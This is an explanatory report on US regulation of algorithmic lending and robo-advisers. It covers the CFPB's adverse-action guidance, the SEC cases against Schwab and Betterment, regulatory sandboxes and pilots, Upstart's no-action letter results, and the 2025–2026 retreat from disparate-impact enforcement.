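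According to Roll Call, Brummer and Michael Kearns, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, discussed on Fintech Beat whether an algorithm can and should be ethical, and what to do about models that don't account for fairness, privacy and bias. Roll Call's summary doesn't include an answer from Brummer. Kearns gives his in *The Ethical Algorithm* (2019), written with Aaron Roth. They propose defining fairness or privacy precisely and building it into the algorithm as a constraint, which usually makes the algorithm less accurate.

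### Which CFPB guidance remains in force

The CFPB once had an explicit position on black-box lending. In May 2022 it announced in Circular 2022-03 that lenders could not use complex algorithms if doing so left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for denying credit (ABA Banking Journal, 2022). In a 2023 circular, it added that lenders could not pick the closest reason on the agency's sample form if it was not the real one. Mogilnicki and Stein (2023), in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law*, objected that the agency was departing from the law and creating uncertainty.

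Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both on May 12, 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. The agency said the withdrawal was not necessarily final, but decided not to enforce or rely on the circulars in the meantime, as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*. It did not dispute their legal analysis, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation*.

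The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the act and Regulation B, so it still applies after the withdrawal. But lenders and applicants have lost the agency's formal statement that a model's complexity is no excuse for failing to give those reasons. Liput (2026), a trade columnist, reported in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* that the CFPB restored this position in a Circular 2026-03 on May 5, 2026. That report is doubtful because its description closely matches the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, and the column may have confused the two.

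Banking regulators have not filled the gap. In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners on banks' use of AI. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) uses "super intelligence" for what most people call AI. The framework covers credit decisions but sets no new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

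According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), Better Markets, a group that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, criticized the OCC for not addressing the risk that AI might reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. The group wants applicants to be guaranteed an explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI. Rejected applicants already have a right to reasons. Better Markets' other proposal, independent audits of lending models, would add more, because auditors could check whether those reasons are true.

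### Betterment's trading halt

Brummer and Yadav's main example of an algorithm in trouble comes from investing. When markets fell sharply after Britain voted to leave the European Union in June 2016, Betterment temporarily stopped trading for its clients. It reasoned that trading costs rise when prices swing, and Brummer and Yadav accept that sparing clients those costs was largely in line with investor protection.

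Regulators questioned whether Betterment had properly disclosed to customers when and how it might restrict their trading. The Massachusetts Secretary of the Commonwealth also asked more broadly whether robo-advisers could act as fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first. That September, the Wall Street Journal reported that a regulator had told Betterment to revise its policies.

Brummer and Yadav use Betterment's trading halt to argue that programmers cannot prepare an algorithm for every event. In a crisis, they say, an automated service may have to withdraw from the market or risk making damaging trades, whereas people may be better at improvising. They call the evidence anecdotal, and it only partly supports their point. By their own account, Betterment stopped trading to save its clients money, and nothing in that account shows that the algorithm failed. The halt could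 equally be an example of people sensibly overriding a machine. Brummer and Yadav also write that regulators would first have had to determine how Betterment was regulated, but this overstates the uncertainty because the firm was already registered with the SEC as an investment adviser.

They also wrote that some algorithms might have to assume that people behave rationally or within set limits, and would struggle to interpret biases and unusual motives, which in lending affect who borrows and who repays. That claim is now dated, and even in 2019 it did not apply to every model. If many people make only the minimum payment out of habit, a model trained on repayment records can pick up the pattern without a theory of why they do it.

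Language models can now read a borrower's own account of a missed payment, which earlier scoring models could use only after someone had turned it into numbers. They can also make it easier for regulators to understand technology, a task Brummer and Yadav expected to burden them. Morrison Foerster noted that the OCC used AI to help prepare its 2026 framework. But a model that can interpret more information can't necessarily explain a lending decision better. In 2023 Koide thought it was unclear whether the explanation methods FinRegLab had tested on credit models would be useful for generative AI.

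### What robo-advisers must tell their clients

In February 2017, eight months after Betterment's halt, SEC staff issued guidance for robo-advisers. It suggested that firms tell clients that an algorithm manages their accounts, what it does, and what its assumptions and limits are. It also suggested that firms disclose their fees, any outside company's role in developing the algorithm, and how much people are involved. Firms were also advised to explain when they might override the algorithm, for example by halting trading when markets are under stress, as Betterment had done.

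The staff also wanted clients to see the most important information in plain language before signing up. Questionnaires should collect enough information to support suitable advice, and firms should have a way to deal with contradictory answers.

Disclosure is of limited help to clients who cannot judge what they are buying. Paterson and colleagues point out that people often turn to automated advice because they lack financial expertise, and that poor results can look like bad luck in the market. They also doubt that sorting clients into broad categories satisfies laws that require advice suited to the individual. Regulators expect someone at the firm to understand and review the algorithm's advice, but have not said what that person should look for beyond compliance with existing law.

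The way choices are presented can also affect what people choose. In *Regulating Robo Advice Across the Financial Services Industry*, Baker (2019) describes an experiment in which researchers told half the participants that "gold" health insurance plans had higher premiums and lower out-of-pocket costs, and told the other half the reverse. Most participants preferred gold either way. Baker concludes that regulators should check whether a firm has tested how its customers respond to the way it presents choices. Such a test could reveal problems even with a complete disclosure.

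In its case against Charles Schwab, the SEC examined whether the firm had disclosed enough about its robo-adviser. The service charged no advisory fee, but it kept part of each portfolio in cash, which Schwab's bank lent out at a profit. The SEC found that from 2015 to 2018 Schwab told clients that a disciplined investment method determined the amount of cash, although Schwab's own analysis showed that the cash would leave clients worse off in most market conditions. In June 2022 three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million, without admitting or denying the findings. Clients could see how much cash they held, but not that Schwab had set the amount with its own revenue in mind. People at the company had made that decision and could have explained it, so it was not a black box in Brummer and Yadav's sense.

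Betterment faced a separate SEC case in 2023 over its service for selling investments at a loss to reduce clients' taxes. The firm had changed its software to check accounts every other day instead of daily without telling clients, and coding errors had prevented some sales. The SEC estimated that clients lost about $4 million in tax benefits across more than 25,000 accounts, and Betterment agreed to pay a $9 million penalty. Even clients who read every disclosure would have been misled, because the description no longer matched the software.

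## How the CFPB, the SEC and other regulators should respond

A firm's description of its software can be out of date or wrong, so a regulator needs its own ways to find out how a product works. Brummer and Yadav compare four tools: informal guidance, pilots, licenses and regulatory sandboxes. They think guidance or a sandbox suits a new technology, while licenses or legislation suit a mature one whose risks are clearer. They also warn against judging a tool by its name, because a "sandbox" can impose heavy compliance costs and a "charter" can leave a firm plenty of room to experiment.

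| Tool | What the firm gets | What the regulator learns | What protects consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal guidance, including no-action letters | The agency's view of the law, or a sign that its staff would not recommend action | Little, because firms rarely have to supply data | Existing law, plus early warnings about practices that worry the agency |
| Pilots | Temporary permission to test a product or practice | Results measured under agreed conditions | The limits of the test |
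| Licenses | Lasting permission for defined activities | Details of the firm, its products and its risks before it enters the market | Screening, disclosure duties and caps |
| Regulatory sandboxes | A trial with real customers under relaxed rules | How a product develops and works in use | Caps on customers and money at risk, with continuing supervision |

### Guidance, pilots and licenses

An agency can issue guidance quickly and change it easily. Brummer and Yadav cite the SEC's 2017 guidance for robo-advisers as an example. A no-action letter covers only the firm that requested it and the facts that firm described. Brummer and Yadav's main criticism is that agencies learn little from either. Ordinary guidance doesn't require public consultation, data or further contact with the firm. An agency with so little information may allow something dangerous or forbid something useful, and may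 not reconsider until another firm asks.

Pilots produce better information. The article's example from consumer finance is Project Catalyst, which the CFPB launched in 2012 to invite companies to propose experiments. The agency looked for "strong, testable potential for substantive benefit to everyday people". In one pilot, the tax preparer H&R Block used better information to encourage customers to save part of their refund, and told them more about savings products at their appointments. But even if a pilot goes well, the firm cannot be sure the agency will allow the product afterward.

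A pilot on lending algorithms could be more ambitious, although the article does not propose one. A lender could offer small loans to a random sample of the applicants with little credit history whom its usual model rejects, and record who repays. A few thousand loans could give the CFPB repayment data that lenders' existing records lack. Some borrowers would default, so the pilot's designers would have to decide who bears the losses and whether the defaults go on borrowers' credit records.

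Licenses can set exact conditions in advance or leave them to the agency, and Brummer and Yadav find problems with both. SEC rules, for example, let start-ups sell shares online to ordinary people, but cap how much each person can invest and, when the article appeared, limited each company to raising about $1 million a year. These rules are clear, but the best companies may ignore the scheme and raise money privately from the rich, leaving weaker ones for small investors.

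The OCC relied on discretion when it offered fintech companies a national bank charter, which would spare them from complying with many separate state laws. It did not explain how it would evaluate and supervise applicants, and state regulators sued. By September 2018, no company had taken up the charter. Such a charter could remove costs, but it could also remove protections for borrowers, because state laws include caps on interest rates.

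### Sandboxes

A sandbox can combine several of these tools. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority admits firms in small groups, gives them restricted licenses, and may add a no-action letter or waive a rule it considers too burdensome. Australia waives its license requirement for twelve months. In return, a firm can have no more than 200 retail clients and A$5 million in total customer exposure, and must be able to compensate clients for losses. Hong Kong admits only authorized banks, so a start-up must find a bank as a partner.

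Regulators may also discover that a rule no longer fits. Brummer and Yadav describe Lending Loop, a Canadian platform that matched borrowers with individual lenders and faced suspension because it had not registered under securities law. After talks with the company and similar platforms, Ontario's regulator let Lending Loop operate under a different category of registration.

Brummer and Yadav doubt that regulators can learn much from a trial with 200 clients about how a robo-adviser will work for a larger and more varied public. They ask what would happen if the service steered a large part of the population into similarly risky funds. They also worry that countries competing for fintech business will approve products too readily.

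A separate calculation shows that a small trial can reveal little about lending. If 10% of borrowers would default in the long run, a trial of 200 could easily produce a default rate from 6% to 14% by chance alone. If 40 of those borrowers belonged to a minority group with the same long-run rate, the group's rate in the trial could easily fall between 2.5% and 20%, so the regulator could not tell whether the model worked equally well for them. A larger trial would give a clearer answer but expose more people to an unproven product.

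When the article appeared, Arizona had a sandbox but federal regulators had none. The CFPB proposed one on December 13, 2018. According to *An Unsafe Sandbox*, the proposal offered firms no-action letters, exemptions by order, and safe harbors, which protect a firm from liability if it meets set conditions.

### What the CFPB learned from Upstart

Project Catalyst also helped run the CFPB's no-action letter program. The program's first letter is a good test of the claim that agencies learn little from informal guidance. The CFPB (2017) issued it on September 14 to Upstart, whose lending model used education and employment history along with credit scores and income. Staff wrote that they did not currently intend to recommend action against the model under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The letter had a three-year term, but staff could revoke it at any time, and it did not bind courts or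 other agencies.

In return, according to the CFPB's announcement at the time, Upstart had to tell the agency about the applications it received, how it chose which loans to approve, how it would reduce risks to consumers, and how its model expanded access for underserved groups. This quarterly reporting made the arrangement closer to a pilot than to the guidance Brummer and Yadav describe.

In August 2019, CFPB officials Ficklin and Watkins published *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*, which gave results from a comparison of Upstart's model with a hypothetical traditional one.

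| Applicants | Change in approvals | Change in average interest rate (APR) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27% more | 16% lower |
| Each tested race, ethnicity and sex group | 23–29% more | 15–17% lower |
| Credit scores of 620 to 660 | About twice as many | Not given |
| Under 25 years old | 32% more | Not given |
| Incomes under $50,000 | 13% more | Not given |

Upstart built the traditional model itself and applied both models to its own applicants. In its application for a second letter, Upstart (2020) explained that the traditional model approximated the information behind a conventional credit score and added facts such as income, loan amount and debt-to-income ratio. The traditional model did not use machine learning. The CFPB did not repeat the calculations.

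The comparison measured the alternative data and machine learning together, so it could not show whether the education and employment data helped. The percentages are also relative, so if the traditional model approved 20 of every 100 applicants, 27% more would be about 25. The results had no separate figure for people without a credit score, the group for whom alternative data matters most.

Upstart reported no disparities for minority, female or older applicants that required further analysis under its compliance plan. The plan was confidential, so outsiders could not tell how large a disparity would have triggered further analysis. Existing gaps could also have widened if approval rates rose 23% for a group that started with a low rate and 29% for a group that started with a higher one, as in the earlier example of groups A and B.

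Upstart reported that its model produced 44% more approvals than the traditional model in 2019, up from 27%, and presented the increase as an improvement. Some of the increase could instead reflect a change in who applied. The company also complained that regulators expected lenders to test AI models for unjustified disparate impact but had not said what results would count as evidence of it. After nearly three years of reports, the CFPB had data from one company, and the industry still had no clear standard.

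The CFPB granted Upstart a second no-action letter in November 2020, which required the company to give notice before making significant changes to its model. On April 13, 2022, Upstart said it planned to add many new variables, and the agency wanted time to review them. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022), Upstart then applied to shorten the letter's term so that it could make the changes promptly. The CFPB treated this as a request to end the arrangement and terminated the letter on June 8. Banking Dive reported that a month earlier, the agency had said its no-action letter and sandbox policies "proved to be ineffective".

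The CFPB learned more from Upstart than Brummer and Yadav's account of guidance would predict. But it relied on the company's own simulations, which is close to what they warn about when agencies depend on supervised firms to interpret data. The agency also lost its special access just as the model was about to change, since a lender that volunteers for extra oversight can leave when that oversight becomes inconvenient.

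### Cooperation, shared standards and industry codes

Brummer and Yadav propose three additions to these tools. They want US agencies to share what they know, and suggest that a company could apply to several at once for a joint decision. They argue that if companies spend less on dealing with separate agencies, regulators can impose tougher conditions without driving small firms out. With robo-advisers, for example, the SEC would still police the advice, while the Federal Reserve could watch for services so large that their failure would threaten the financial system. Brummer and Yadav expect agencies to fight over jurisdiction, but note that they already meet in the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body set up after the 2008 crisis.

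Upstart's case suggests that regulators will not cooperate just because the option is available. On its 2020 application form, the CFPB asked whether the company wanted it to coordinate with other regulators. Upstart declined, even though the banks that used its model had regulators of their own.

Brummer and Yadav also call for international standards, so that a product approved under lax rules in one country does not spread risk to others. They suggest working through existing groups such as the International Organization of Securities Commissions. International standards matter more for investment software sold in many countries than for a lender with only American borrowers.

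Brummer and Yadav's remaining proposal is private monitoring. Companies would write codes of conduct, watch one another, and punish bad behavior by damaging the offender's reputation or excluding it from the market. Regulators could learn about the technology from a trade association, with less risk of falling under the influence of one or two big firms. Brummer and Yadav want this to supplement "robust public oversight", and acknowledge that self-regulation of privately traded derivatives fell well short before 2008.

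In lending, private monitoring would probably catch problems that competitors can see, such as misleading advertisements, but miss a model that rejects reliable applicants from one group. An industry code might be more useful for testing. If all lenders compared their models with the same published benchmark, a company could no longer make its own model look better by choosing a weak one for comparison.

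### Disparate impact in 2025 and 2026

Since the article appeared, federal policy has turned against disparate-impact claims. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give them low priority in enforcement. On November 13, the CFPB proposed removing them from Regulation B, according to Financial Services Perspectives (2026). Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the CFPB adopted the rule as proposed despite about 64,500 comments, most of which opposed it.

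The CFPB published its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), on April 22, 2026, and it took effect on July 21. The agency now holds that the act does not authorize disparate-impact liability. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricts the special programs that for-profit lenders may offer to underserved groups.

The change matters for unintended harm; intentional discrimination remains illegal. In the earlier illustration, a model charged group D more because many of its members shopped at a discount store. On the CFPB's reading, a lender would not break the act by considering where borrowers shop, even if another model predicted repayment equally well with less harm to D.

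Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's final rule recalibrates fair lending enforcement* (2026) defends the rule as a return to the statute's text and to practical compliance. Upstart's complaint partly supports this defense, since lenders did not know how large a disparity was acceptable. But the CFPB could have addressed that uncertainty by publishing a testing standard. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* objects that the rule guts the agency's fair lending enforcement.

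The Federal Trade Commission also ended disparate-impact enforcement in August, according to Berry (2026) in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. New Jersey, by contrast, has its own new disparate-impact rule. Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that the association argues the rule pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices.

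The CFPB's rule is in court too. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued on October 29, according to Rouzer. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts this as the second challenge. Although the CFPB has simplified its own regulation, a national lender may still have to test for disparate impact to satisfy some states, without knowing whether the federal rule will survive.

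### Investment software and bank models

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule for brokers and advisers that use technology to predict or guide investors' behavior. Firms would have had to find conflicts that put their own interests ahead of investors' and eliminate or neutralize them. Disclosing a conflict would not have been enough, so the proposal went further than the disclosure duties at issue in the Schwab case. Critics said its definition of technology was broad enough to cover a spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew the proposal on June 12, 2025, along with 13 others.

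Banking agencies revised their guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a faulty model or misuses a sound one. In *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Scale Back ECOA Protections*, Burlingham describes the new approach as "more flexible, principles-based". Banks can apply broad principles to new kinds of model without waiting for a new rule, but they may find it harder to predict what an examiner will accept.

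### The dispute over room for innovation

In 2014, Daniel Gorfine and Brummer called for rules better suited to start-ups. Gorfine later ran LabCFTC, an office that the US derivatives regulator created to work with fintech companies and advise them on compliance. Michelle Bowman, who became the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision in 2025, made a related argument about AI in a November 2024 speech, saying that regulators should be open to its use in banking and should check whether existing rules already cover the risks before writing new ones.

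State attorneys general have worried more about what consumers lose. In February 2019, a group of them opposed the CFPB's plans for a sandbox and broader no-action letters, arguing that the agency had no authority to grant companies such sweeping immunity.

Upstart's results give each side some support. If the company's figures are right, insisting on traditional models would have denied loans to many people and charged others more. But the attorneys general could point out that the public had to take those figures largely on trust. Too much caution by regulators is also easier to notice than too little, because a company knows when a regulator delays its product and can complain, while a borrower who pays too much because of a faulty model may never find out.

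In their article, Brummer and Yadav take a position between the two camps. They favor experiments and want regulators to make room for useful products, but only if agencies gather information, work together and keep public oversight strong. Repealing a rule does none of these things by itself. The article came out before Upstart's results, the SEC's proposal and the CFPB's change of policy on disparate impact, so it is not evidence of what either author thinks of them.
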